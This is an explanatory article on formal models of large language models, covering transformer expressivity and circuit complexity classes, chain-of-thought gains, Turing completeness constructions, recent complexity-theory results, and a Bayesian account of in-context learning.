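# Formal models of what large language models can and cannot do

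## What a formal model of a language model claims

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Such networks power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in theoretical computer science, statistics and machine learning try to prove what these networks can and cannot do. Their correct results can look contradictory because they concern different idealisations of the real network. For example, a language model can run any computer program under one set of assumptions, but under another it cannot tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

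### Tokens, prediction and loss

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 50,000 for the GPT models according to Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, on The a16z Show's *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026). In Misra's example, "synthesis" and "shake" each have a substantial probability of following the word "protein", while almost every other token has a probability near zero. The words after that are likely to concern gyms and exercise if the next word is "shake", or biology if it is "synthesis". Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, as a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare explains. Drawing tokens one after another according to these probabilities produces new text.

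Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to lower its cross-entropy, which is the average surprise of the token that actually comes next. If the model gave that token probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "shake", "synthesis" and "bar", which follow "protein" in a half, a quarter and a quarter of cases respectively. A model that predicts exactly those proportions has a cross-entropy of ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a cross-entropy of 1.58 bits, and one that swaps the probabilities of "shake" and "synthesis" has 1.75. A model that gives "bar" a probability of zero has infinite cross-entropy, because "bar" sometimes occurs.

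Even the perfect predictor has a loss of 1.5 bits, because the text is uncertain. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures only the excess over that minimum, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. The excess is zero when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, whether or not that text is true.

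A network with only this training is a base model. It can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In an example from *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), the model is given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" and answers 12, because the examples fit the rule a + b + 1.

### The transformer and what surrounds it

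Nearly all current large language models use a design called the transformer. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe its steps in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes both the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention lets each position draw on earlier ones. It compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at that position and each earlier one, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses them to average a third set of vectors, the "values". A small network then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector at the final position.

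The designers fix the number of layers in advance. A model with a hundred layers applies a hundred rounds of processing whether the input is ten words long or ten thousand. A longer input increases the work done in parallel within each round, but not the number of rounds. Many of the limits that theorists have proved rely on this fact.

A language model generates text one token at a time. The model calculates probabilities for the next token, the software draws a token and appends it to the input, and the model runs again on the longer input. The calculation is deterministic, but the software draws the token at random according to the probabilities, often from a shortlist of the most likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

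Because each output becomes input, a model can also write intermediate text and use it to work out an answer. This text is called a chain of thought, and each token in it gives the model another pass through its layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers allowed to write a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those that must answer at once, so a limit on a single pass need not apply to a model that writes out its steps first.

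Companies rarely release a base model as a chatbot without further training. In reinforcement learning, one common method, the model generates whole answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more probable. The score may come from human ratings or from a verifier, meaning anything outside the model's predictions that distinguishes good outputs from bad, such as a proof checker or a unit test for code. In a talk summarised by Princeton University, the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora described such further training as teaching models to access and apply their internal knowledge more effectively. The goal of this training is no longer to match the frequencies of a body of text, so a theorem that assumes pure next-token training may apply to the base model but not to the finished product.

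### Object, assumptions, conclusion

A formal model replaces the real network with an idealised object. Researchers state assumptions about that object and prove what follows from them. For example, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no one-layer transformer can compute parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or an odd number of ones. Their idealised transformer calculates with exact real numbers, and they assume that its size is fixed and that it uses the same weights for inputs of every length.

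The proof uses sensitivity, the number of bits in an input that would each change the answer if flipped. Every flip changes parity, so its average sensitivity on strings of n bits is n, the highest value possible. In a single layer, each token contributes separately to the attention average. Once the last bit is fixed, the output of attention is therefore a set of ratios of linear functions of the other bits. The final answer depends on a fixed number of such functions through a formula that does not change with n. A 2014 theorem by Kane on polynomial inequalities then limits the average sensitivity to about √n, up to a power of log n. Parity far exceeds this limit. Majority, the task of deciding whether more than half the bits are ones, has an average sensitivity of about √n, and one layer can compute it.

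Whether transformers can compute parity depends on how the transformer is defined. The same researchers construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity at every length, using the ordinary weighted-average form of attention. Hahn proved in 2020 that no fixed number of layers is enough for a simplified transformer in which each attention operation picks out exactly one position. Numerical precision also matters. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, cites a proof that transformers with infinitely precise numbers are Turing complete (able to run any program) and another that standard transformers with finite precision are not.

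### What weights allow, what training finds, what a product does

A four-layer transformer can compute parity, but this doesn't show that training would ever find the right weights. Theorists distinguish expressivity, which is what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, from learnability, which is what training on a given kind of data actually leads it to compute. The two are hard to tell apart from a model's behaviour alone. Kozachinskiy and colleagues describe an engineer whose network's accuracy stays below any acceptable level. The network may be so large that it overfits (memorises its training examples), the search for good weights may have got stuck, or no good weights may exist.

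The difficulty with parity appears to lie in the search for weights during training. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, found that the loss landscape for parity becomes steeper as training inputs get longer, so that small changes to the weights reduce accuracy more, while the landscape for majority hardly changes. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers find easy or hard with the results of training small transformers on a range of tasks. The networks failed to fit even their training examples on parity. Several of the theories correctly classified parity as hard, but their explanation, limited expressivity, is probably wrong.

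None of the seven accounted for the whole pattern of successes and failures. Verdicts of "hard" held up much better than verdicts of "easy", because an "easy" verdict tends to rest on weights that a theorist constructed by hand, and training may not find them. In other cases, "easy" means only that the theory does not rule the task out.

A deployed system, such as a commercial assistant, combines trained weights with instructions, a sampling procedure, room for a chain of thought and often tools, such as the ability to run code. Given a thousand bits, it could keep a running tally in writing, or write a two-line program and report the result. The theorem about one layer and one pass covers neither method. Altabaa and colleagues also tested large pretrained models and found that they behave differently from small transformers trained from scratch, so a theory of the architecture alone is not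 enough to explain how a deployed system behaves.

### Every input and every length

Kozachinskiy and colleagues count a transformer as computing a function only if it gives the right answer on every input of every length. This is a worst-case standard, whereas an average-case standard measures how often the answer is right when inputs are drawn from a stated distribution.

Worst-case and average performance can differ enormously. A program that always answers "no" when asked whether twenty bits are all ones fails in the worst case, because it gets the string of twenty ones wrong, but it is right on the other 1,048,575 of the 1,048,576 possible strings. If half of all users ask about the string of twenty ones, its accuracy falls to 50%, so the average means little without knowing how often each string comes up. Cross-entropy is an average of this kind, taken over the training text, and situations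 that are rare in that text barely affect it.

Most theorems about what transformers can express are also asymptotic, meaning that they concern inputs that grow without limit. Kolaitis and Sengupta defend this as a useful abstraction, while noting that a real model has a maximum input length, called its context window, which might be 256,000 tokens. Theorists have a good reason to ignore this maximum, because at any fixed length there are only finitely many inputs, and a large enough network can compute any yes-or-no function of them. The size of the obvious construction grows exponentially with the length, however, so once the length is fixed, the question becomes how large a network must be to do the task.

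An asymptotic limit can also take effect only at longer inputs than its wording suggests. The cap on average sensitivity for one-layer transformers is √n multiplied by an unspecified power of log n. If that power were two, with logarithms to base 2 and no further constant, the cap for strings of 10,000 bits would be about 17,700. Parity's sensitivity at that length is 10,000, so the cap would exclude nothing. It would fall below parity's sensitivity only for strings longer than 65,536 bits. These figures are only illustrative, but the same caution applies to any result that shows failure "for sufficiently long inputs".

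### Two informal views and a conversation

Much public argument about language models does not use theorems. One view is that the models mimic patterns. Bender and colleagues (2021) called them "stochastic parrots", which Balsinde (2025) interprets as implying that they repeat what they saw in training. People who hold this view do not accept fluent text as evidence of reasoning.

The other view is that today's models are the start of open-ended self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI until it far exceeds human intelligence. In *AI as Social Technology*, a critical essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace this idea to the "Singularity" that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge described in 1993.

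On 13 October 2025, Misra discussed a formal model of language models with Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, in the a16z Podcast episode *Columbia CS Professor* (2025), subtitled "Why LLMs Can't Discover New Science". Misra treats a language model as a Bayesian predictor, which weighs hypotheses by how well they fit the text so far. Such a predictor does more than repeat, because it can work out probabilities for a new prompt. According to a machine-made summary of the episode, Misra said that models can improve themselves up to a point, beyond which they can only generate what they were trained on.

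In *Language models*, Misra (2025) uses a thought experiment to illustrate the limits of language models. Misra claims that any language model trained on pre-1915 physics, even with unlimited computing power, might refine Newtonian approximations and connect existing results but would never derive Einstein's relativity, because that requires a new conceptual structure.

The claim has the form of a formal result, with an object (any language model), assumptions (old data, unlimited computing power) and a conclusion (never), but it lacks a derivation. Misra supports it with measurements in controlled settings, where transformers came within 0.1 bits of correct Bayesian inference. Those measurements are good evidence about how a transformer updates its predictions when researchers can calculate the right answer, but they do not by themselves show what every possible model would fail to do with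 unlimited resources. It is also unclear whether the claim means that no weights could yield relativity or only that training on old physics would not lead to such weights, and whether it covers a system connected to a laboratory and a proof checker.

People who see language models as mimics, people who expect runaway improvement, and theorists such as Misra disagree about whether models learn procedures that carry over to new cases or shortcuts that happen to fit their training data. They also disagree about whether models can produce ideas that aren't in the data, and whether training on their own outputs gives them new abilities or only brings out existing ones. Some errors might persist with any amount of data and computing power, but they disagree about which. When any of them cites a theorem, someone has to check whether its assumptions hold for the systems people actually use.

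## Language models as limited computers

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them, such as time, memory, or sequential steps. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal, David Chiang, Zhiyuan Li and other theorists have used it to work out which problems a transformer can solve. In their view, a transformer does a lot of computation for each token but little of it in sequence, so a single pass through its layers suits only problems that split into many small parts. Each token it writes adds another pass, so with a long enough chain of thought it could carry out any efficient algorithm.

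The Chomsky hierarchy, an older scheme, ranks languages by the kind of machine that can recognise them while reading one symbol at a time. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider circuits a better comparison, because a transformer processes all of its input at once through a fixed number of stages.

### Circuits and their classes

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates. Bits enter at one end, each gate combines the bits that reach it, and the last gate gives a yes-or-no answer. The number of gates is the circuit's size, and the longest path from an input to the answer is its depth. Gates at the same level can work at once, so depth corresponds to time. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length n. They usually require polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

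| Class | What it allows | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Polynomial size and constant depth; NOT gates, and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Does a string contain two ones in a row? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output a one if more than half of their inputs are ones | Are more than half of the bits ones? |
| NC1 | Polynomial size and depth proportional to log n; no gate has more than two inputs | Is a nested formula of ANDs and ORs true? |
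| P | Anything an ordinary computer can finish in polynomial time | What does a given circuit, of any depth, output? |

Each class contains the one above it in the table. TC0 lies inside NC1, for example, because a network of two-input gates about log n levels deep can replace one majority gate. Theorists have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0, since no AC0 family computes majority or parity. They have proved much less about how the larger classes differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 could still equal P, although theorists believe that P is far larger.

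Theorists also require a circuit family to be uniform, meaning that a single simple algorithm can build the circuit for any input length. Without this requirement, a family can solve problems that no computer program can. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*. Suppose all programs are numbered, and the task is to accept a string of N ones if program N eventually halts. No program can do this for every N, but a non-uniform circuit family can, because each circuit handles only one length and can have the one-bit answer for that length built in. Theorists also require uniformity of transformers whenever a construction gives the model more width or precision for longer inputs.

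### Why one pass fits into a shallow circuit

Under the main upper bound, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0. Logarithmic precision means that, for inputs of length n, the model stores every number in at most c·log₂ n bits, where c is a constant. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so with c = 2 each number could have up to about 40 bits. That is enough to record a position in the text or count how often a word occurs.

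The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. It relies on the fact that a function of c·log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs. A constant-depth circuit with polynomially many gates can therefore contain the function's complete lookup table.

A token's initial vector depends only on the token and its position, so a lookup table can supply it. The attention score between two positions depends only on two short vectors, so the circuit can look up all n² scores in parallel. To turn scores into weights, the model exponentiates each one and divides by their total. Tables can handle the exponentials and the division, but the total and the weighted average that follows are both sums of n numbers. The circuit needs majority gates to compute these sums in constant depth, because AND and OR gates alone cannot. With some constant inputs added, majority gates can test whether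 at least k of n bits are ones, for every k in parallel, which makes the addition possible. The small network that ends each layer acts on one position at a time, so it needs only tables.

Each transformer layer becomes a fixed number of circuit levels. If that number were 10, a model with 100 layers would become a circuit of depth 1,000 at every input length.

Constant precision means that each number has the same number of bits at every input length. Under this assumption the bound falls to AC0, because the sums become much simpler. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that every floating-point format has a cap k, beyond which further copies of a number no longer change a sum, provided the terms are added in increasing order. The running total becomes so large that the next term is lost to rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI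 hardware, adding ones one at a time never gets past 256, because the format cannot represent 257 exactly and rounds it back down. A circuit therefore only has to count the occurrences of each possible value up to k. AND and OR gates can do this by testing every group of k positions, and an input of length n has at most n^k such groups.

Therefore, no fixed number of layers is enough to compute parity at constant precision, so the four-layer parity transformer from the previous section must use numbers whose precision grows with the input length.

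Altabaa and colleagues point out that the AC0 result assumes the model rounds after every arithmetic operation. If the model instead added n short numbers exactly and rounded only the average, the rounded average could still show whether more than half of the bits were ones, which no AC0 circuit can determine. Knowing that a model uses 16-bit numbers is therefore not enough to tell which bound applies. Real models also don't clearly fall under one bound, since log₂ of a 256,000-token context window is about 18, close to the 16 bits that the hardware provides.

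Some theorems assume that the model computes with exact real numbers, whose digits can each hold the whole input. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that this assumption can greatly increase the model's power, and that researchers widely regard it as unrealistic.

### Tracking five cups

A shell game is the standard example of a problem that looks too sequential for one pass. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and the task is to give their final order after a long list of swaps, such as "swap positions 2 and 4". There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, and a person following along only has to remember the current one, however long the list is.

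The task is in NC1 because the swaps can be combined in pairs. Each pair of neighbouring swaps becomes a single rearrangement, and neighbouring rearrangements are combined in the same way until one remains. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, and doubling its length adds one more.

Tracking five shuffled cups is also among the hardest problems in NC1. Barrington proved in 1989 that composing rearrangements of five objects is complete for the class, so every problem in NC1 can be turned into a problem about cups by a simple translation. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) draws on this result. Barrington's translation represents "true" by a shuffle that moves all five cups around a cycle, and "false" by leaving the cups alone. It computes the AND of two statements by performing the first statement's shuffle, then the second's, then undoing the first, then undoing the second. If either statement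 is false, the cups end up where they started. If both are true and the shuffles are suitably chosen, the result is another five-cup cycle, which can represent "true" in the next step. With four cups or fewer, a few repetitions of this procedure always return the cups to their starting positions, even when every statement is true, so the example needs five.

Each level of a formula makes the list of shuffles four times as long, so a formula with log₂ n levels gives about n² shuffles, each taking at most four swaps. One pass of a log-precision transformer can't track the cups at every length unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class, because if it could, TC0 would contain all of NC1.

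A model that writes down the order after each swap avoids the problem. Starting from ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE. Swapping 2 and 4 then gives BDCAE, and swapping 1 and 5 gives EDCAB. Each new line depends only on the previous line and one swap. There are 120 orders and ten possible swaps, so the model needs a table of 1,200 entries and a way to find the next swap in the list. The work is still sequential, but the model does it in its written output, with one line per swap.

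### How many written steps are enough

The gain depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input. In theory, a logarithmic number adds nothing, and the model stays in TC0 with logarithmic precision and in AC0 with constant precision. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a short proof for TC0. If the model writes at most c·log₂ n tokens, the number of transcripts it could write is polynomial in n, so a circuit can include a checker for each one. Each checker tests whether every token in its transcript is the one the model would have written at that point, and whether the transcript ends in "yes". An OR gate combines the results. The construction adds at most two levels to the depth.

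A polynomial number of transcripts can still be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an input of 1,000 tokens, ten written tokens allow more than 10^46 transcripts. So a short chain of thought may still help a real model, even though the theorem shows that it leaves the model in the same class.

A model can solve the cups problem if the number of tokens it writes is proportional to the input length, n. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that this many tokens also lets it compute every function that a computer can calculate in linear time, but doesn't let it solve problems that require more than n² time. This limit makes sense because a model that writes n tokens and compares each with all earlier ones makes about n² comparisons.

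Transformers that write a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. They cannot solve problems outside P, because an ordinary computer can simulate polynomially many passes in polynomial time. To show that they can solve every problem in P, Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) made a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed list of rules. For each step, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved.

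The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out the symbol under the machine's head from the transcript. It adds up the past moves to find the head's position, searches for the last step in which the head was there, and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote in that step. After the moves right, right, left, for example, the head is back at the cell it visited in the second step, so the current symbol is the one the machine wrote then.

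The equivalence with P assumes logarithmic precision and "average-hard" attention, which divides all its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. Real models use softmax attention, the ordinary weighted average. Some of the papers from 2026 aim to extend the theory to softmax attention.

### Filler tokens, repeated layers and growing depth

The upper bounds for a single pass are probably loose. Li and colleagues (2024) showed that transformers can match AC0 and TC0 exactly if their width grows polynomially with the input. But Altabaa and colleagues report a conjecture that transformers of constant width can't solve every problem in TC0. One reason is that attention compares about n² pairs of positions in each layer, while a TC0 circuit might have n³ or n¹⁰ gates.

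Filler tokens can expand what a transformer can compute. Svete and colleagues study transformers whose input ends in blank symbols, such as dots, whose number is polynomial in the input length. The blanks carry no information, but each one gives the model another position at which to calculate. With this padding, transformers with constant precision can solve exactly the problems in AC0, and those whose precision grows with input length can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

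With padding, other details matter much less. Softmax and average-hard attention give the same results, and extra width or precision beyond the logarithmic level adds nothing. The model needs only enough room at each position to tell the positions apart, so its width times its precision must be at least proportional to log n. Without padding, small changes to these details often change what the model can compute. The padded results are therefore a better guide to what matters, which is numerical precision and depth.

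Padding lets the model do more work in parallel but adds no sequential steps, because all the blank tokens are there from the start. A chain of thought of the same length is much more powerful, since each token can depend on the ones before it. Even with a polynomial amount of padding, the model cannot solve the cups problem if TC0 and NC1 differ.

Svete and colleagues also consider models that add rounds by passing the input through the same block of layers repeatedly. If the number of repetitions grows as log n, growing precision gives TC1, which resembles TC0 but allows depth proportional to log n. TC1 contains NC1, so such a model can track the cups without writing anything. With (log n)^d repetitions, growing precision gives TC^d and constant precision gives AC^d. Over all d, these classes make up NC, which contains the problems that parallel computers solve very fast. If NC is smaller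 than P, which nobody has proved, some problems need a long chain of thought, and no such number of repetitions can solve them.

A designer can also build a deeper model for longer inputs. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) constructs a transformer that combines neighbouring pieces of the input in a tree, as in the pairwise method for the cups. This transformer handles any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, and its depth grows with the logarithm of the maximum input length.

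Because a logarithm grows so slowly, this result makes the limit matter much less at practical lengths. If each round of combining took three layers, a 99-layer model could do 33 rounds, enough for more than eight billion swaps. The TC0 bound is asymptotic, so it does not show that a hundred-layer model must fail on a list of a thousand swaps. If such a model does fail, the more likely explanation is that training did not produce the right weights.

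Some newer language models, called diffusion language models, fill in or change many tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right. According to *LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model that fixes each token once it has filled it in stays in TC0 if it takes a logarithmic number of steps. A model that can keep rewriting its tokens can solve everything in NC1, even with a workspace of constant size. For the cups, it could store only their current order and overwrite it after each swap. The two results do not isolate the effect of rewriting, because the second model also takes more steps, a polynomial number. An ordinary model with that many steps can solve everything in P, but it needs a transcript of polynomial length, so the benefit of rewriting is that it saves space.

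### Running any program

If the chain of thought has no length limit, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine and so run any program. Theorists have proved this several times under different assumptions. The table, based on a comparison by Brösamle and Eckstein, shows what each construction needs to simulate a machine for t steps.

| Construction | Attention | Layers | Bits per number | Tokens written |
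|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) | Average-hard | Constant | About log t | About t |
| Li and colleagues (2024) | Softmax | Constant | Constant | About t log t |
| Jiang and colleagues (2026) | Softmax | Constant | About t | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | About log t | About log log t | About t |

The construction in each row avoids one unrealistic assumption but makes another. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the number of parameters grows faster than t because the model needs problem-specific position codes. Jiang and colleagues use one fixed softmax transformer for all inputs, but it would write an astronomical amount of text to simulate even a hundred steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the same result as needing only logarithmic precision. The two descriptions agree because the transcript is exponentially long in t, so the logarithm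 of its length is about t.

Brösamle and Eckstein's own model needs to be only slightly larger for longer computations, and it needs hardly any more precision. They calculate that bfloat16 numbers would be enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. Rounding can break earlier constructions at short lengths, even with 32-bit numbers, because those constructions depend on tiny differences between attention scores.

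In summarised reasoning, the model stops from time to time, writes a summary, and continues from the summary alone. An ordinary chain of thought keeps every step in the context, so the context grows with the computation's running time. With summaries, it grows only with the memory the computation needs. The difference is large for a search that goes through many guesses but only has to store the current one.

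To test this, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. The models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size with an ordinary chain of thought failed once the context grew beyond a certain length. Under the older theory, higher precision should help these models, but moving from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. Larger models did better, as the new theory predicts. The experiment covers one task and one kind of network, but it is a rare direct comparison of different remedies suggested by two theorems.

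The details of a model can also reduce what a transformer can compute. In 2021, Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved that a transformer with one part that reads the input and another that writes the output can run any program, given exact fractions, average-hard attention and information about each token's position. Ahvonen and colleagues study the same two-part design with floating-point numbers, softmax attention and no information about position. Their version can only count how many times each token occurs in the input, up to a fixed cap. It can recognise inputs with exactly five As, but not inputs with more As than Bs.

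If such a model never stops generating text, its output ends in a loop that contains each token at most once, because the earlier text eventually adds no new information and the current token alone determines the next one. An unlimited chain of thought is therefore not enough for universal computation, since the model must also be able to find the right place in the text it has generated.

Turing completeness is a weak requirement. A Turing machine with a short list of rules can run any program written on its tape, and the theorems show that some transformer can follow such a list. They do not show whether a trained model follows long procedures without mistakes.

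### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

The limit on the cups depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. AI settled many questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, as Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026), and more results followed in November. One of the October manuscripts proves that random choices add no power to programs with very little memory. None of these results seems to separate TC0 from NC1, so the conjecture appears to be still open in early December 2026.

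The best evidence comes from *threshold circuits*, whose gates take weighted votes and include majority gates as a special case. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (November 2026) gives the best known lower bound on the size of such circuits with only two layers and unrestricted weights, about n^2.5. This is very far from what would be needed to prove that TC0 and NC1 differ, because such a proof, in its usual form, would show that some problem in NC1 needs more than polynomial size at every constant depth, including depth two.

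AI has made progress on the weaker class, AC0. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), OpenAI broke a four-decade-old barrier for depth-three circuits. But those circuits lack the majority gates that make TC0 hard to analyse. Razborov and Rudich showed in the 1990s that the main techniques for proving lower bounds cannot work against TC0 if certain cryptographic functions are secure.

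In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, which means that computing a matrix function called the permanent takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than circuits that work on bits. The result therefore does not separate the traditional complexity classes either, or provide a technique for doing so.

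Experts disagree about how soon such techniques will arrive. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof that P differs from NP in a human lifetime, by people or machines. He points out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that such a proof would have to show, among other things, that every possible set of neural network weights fails on certain problems. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he feels a proof is now close. A run of results changed his mind, including OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication, which he had expected to be nearly as hard as P versus NP. A proof that P differs from NP would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1, but the methods might carry over.

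The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ could also be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis turned out to be in October. If the two classes were equal, the argument that a model can't track the cups in one pass would fail. The padded transformers of Svete and colleagues can solve every problem in TC0, so they could also solve the cup problem if the equality held for uniform circuits.

### Limits that need no conjecture

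In 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit that does not depend on an unproven conjecture. They used communication complexity, which measures how many bits separate parties must exchange to solve a problem together.

Suppose a one-layer transformer reads a table of employees and their managers, then a table of managers and their offices, and then the question of which office Kim's manager has. The last position must query both tables at once, before it has the manager's name. Any manager could be Kim's, so the attention output from the second table must contain every manager's office. For n managers and n offices, that takes n·log₂ n bits. If the attention heads return 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, they carry 65,536 bits, which is too few once the table has more than about 5,300 entries. A second layer solves the problem because its query can use the manager's name.

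Chen, Peng and Wu extended this argument to any fixed number of layers. They proved that a model with L layers can follow a chain of L such lookups only if its width, which includes the number of attention heads and the numerical precision, grows as some power of n. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier, and so does a chain of thought, because the model can write down each intermediate answer.

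Their theorem covers models in which each position can draw only on earlier ones, as in nearly all current chatbots. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a similar theorem for models in which positions can also draw on later ones would be much harder to prove, because it would imply new lower bounds for a type of constant-depth circuit, which would itself be a breakthrough.

The unconditional result is also weaker than the conditional one. For any fixed number of lookups, the task is well inside TC0, so a somewhat wider or deeper model can do it. The theorem gives a lower bound on the width a model needs if it has too few layers, and for a model with a hundred layers that bound may be very small at any realistic input length.

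## Language models as Bayesian predictors

Complexity theory treats a language model as a computer with limited resources. Another line of research ignores those limits and uses Bayesian statistics to work out what a model would predict if training worked perfectly. This approach explains how a model can learn from examples in its prompt, and it has led to some unusually precise experiments. Misra also uses it to argue that language models cannot make fundamental discoveries, but that much larger claim does not follow from the mathematics.

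### The best possible prediction

Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin. Fair coins land heads half the time, and biased coins land heads 90% of the time. A model trains on records of tosses, each from a single coin, that don't state which kind of coin was used. The model is then given three heads in a row and has to predict the fourth toss.

Suppose a model is trained on records of tosses from 1,000 fair coins and 1,000 biased coins that land heads 90% of the time. About 125 of the fair coins and 729 of the biased ones start with three heads. In these 854 records, the fourth toss is heads about 719 times, or 84% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, so after three heads, the best possible model gives heads a probability of 84%.

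A statistician could reach the same figure by reasoning about the coin. After three heads, the probability that the coin is biased is 729/854, or about 85%. Averaging the probability of heads over the two kinds of coin gives the posterior predictive probability, 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 84%. A model that only matches frequencies therefore makes the same predictions as someone who infers the kind of coin from the evidence.

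Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove this for any family of tasks. Let θ stand for the hidden task, π(θ) for how often that task occurs in training, c for the examples seen so far, x for a new question and y for its answer. For any fixed x and c, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probability for y equals the true probability p(y | x, c). Splitting that probability up by task gives the best predictor:

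q*(y | x, c) = Σ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | c), summed over all tasks θ.

The second factor, p(θ | c), is proportional to π(θ) times the probability of the examples in c under task θ. If the tasks vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

The prior, π(θ), is the mix of tasks in the training data. If only one coin in a hundred were biased, the best prediction after three heads would be 52% instead of 84%. The theorem covers every architecture because it describes the function that minimizes the training loss, not the network that must compute it. It assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent this function. It does not constrain predictions in contexts that never occur in training, since these do not affect the loss.

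### In-context learning and the giant table

In 2021, Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma used this idea to explain in-context learning. In their account, each training document has a hidden concept that shapes its text, and a model has to infer that concept to predict the next word well. The examples in a prompt are also evidence about a concept. In the earlier prompt that began "1 + 3 = 5", the examples make ordinary addition less likely and the rule a + b + 1 more likely. This inference happens while the network calculates its next-token probabilities.

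Siddhartha Dalal and Misra's *Beyond the Black Box: A Statistical Model for LLM Reasoning and Inference* (not the survey with the same main title) extends this account to all text. It describes a table with one column for every token and one row for every possible prompt. Each row lists the probability that each token comes next after that prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the table would have 50,000^8000 rows, or about 10^37,592.

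No computer could store this table, but most of its rows are for gibberish that nobody will type, and most entries in the remaining rows are close to zero. In Dalal and Misra's model, a network learns a compressed version of the table from a sample of the world's text. Given a new prompt, it interpolates between the rows for similar prompts, then updates the result using the prompt as evidence.

A continuity theorem supports the interpolation step. It assumes that mixing the vectors that represent two prompts mixes their next-token probabilities in the same proportions, which implies that similar vectors give similar probabilities. Real models don't satisfy this assumption, because their last step exponentiates scores. Suppose there are only two tokens, one prompt scores them equally, and another gives the first token a lead of 4. The first token's probabilities are then 50% and 98%. Halfway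 between the prompts, its lead is 2 and its probability is 88%, but the assumption requires 74%. Similar vectors still give similar probabilities, because an ordinary transformer is built from continuous functions. But continuity doesn't limit how fast the probabilities can change between two nearby vectors, so it doesn't guarantee that interpolation produces the right answer.

Dalal and Misra also show how a few examples could override what a model learned in training. Suppose that label A has a prior count of 0.3 and label B has 0.01, so B starts with a probability of 3%. One example with label B raises this to 77%, and three raise it to 91%. With counts ten times as large, the starting probability is the same, but three examples raise it only to 51%. Dalal and Misra suggest that larger models have smaller counts, because they spread their knowledge over more labels, and that this explains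 why they adapt faster to swapped labels. However, they chose the counts for illustration and did not measure them in a real model. One could equally argue that larger models should have larger counts, and so adapt more slowly, because they train on more text.

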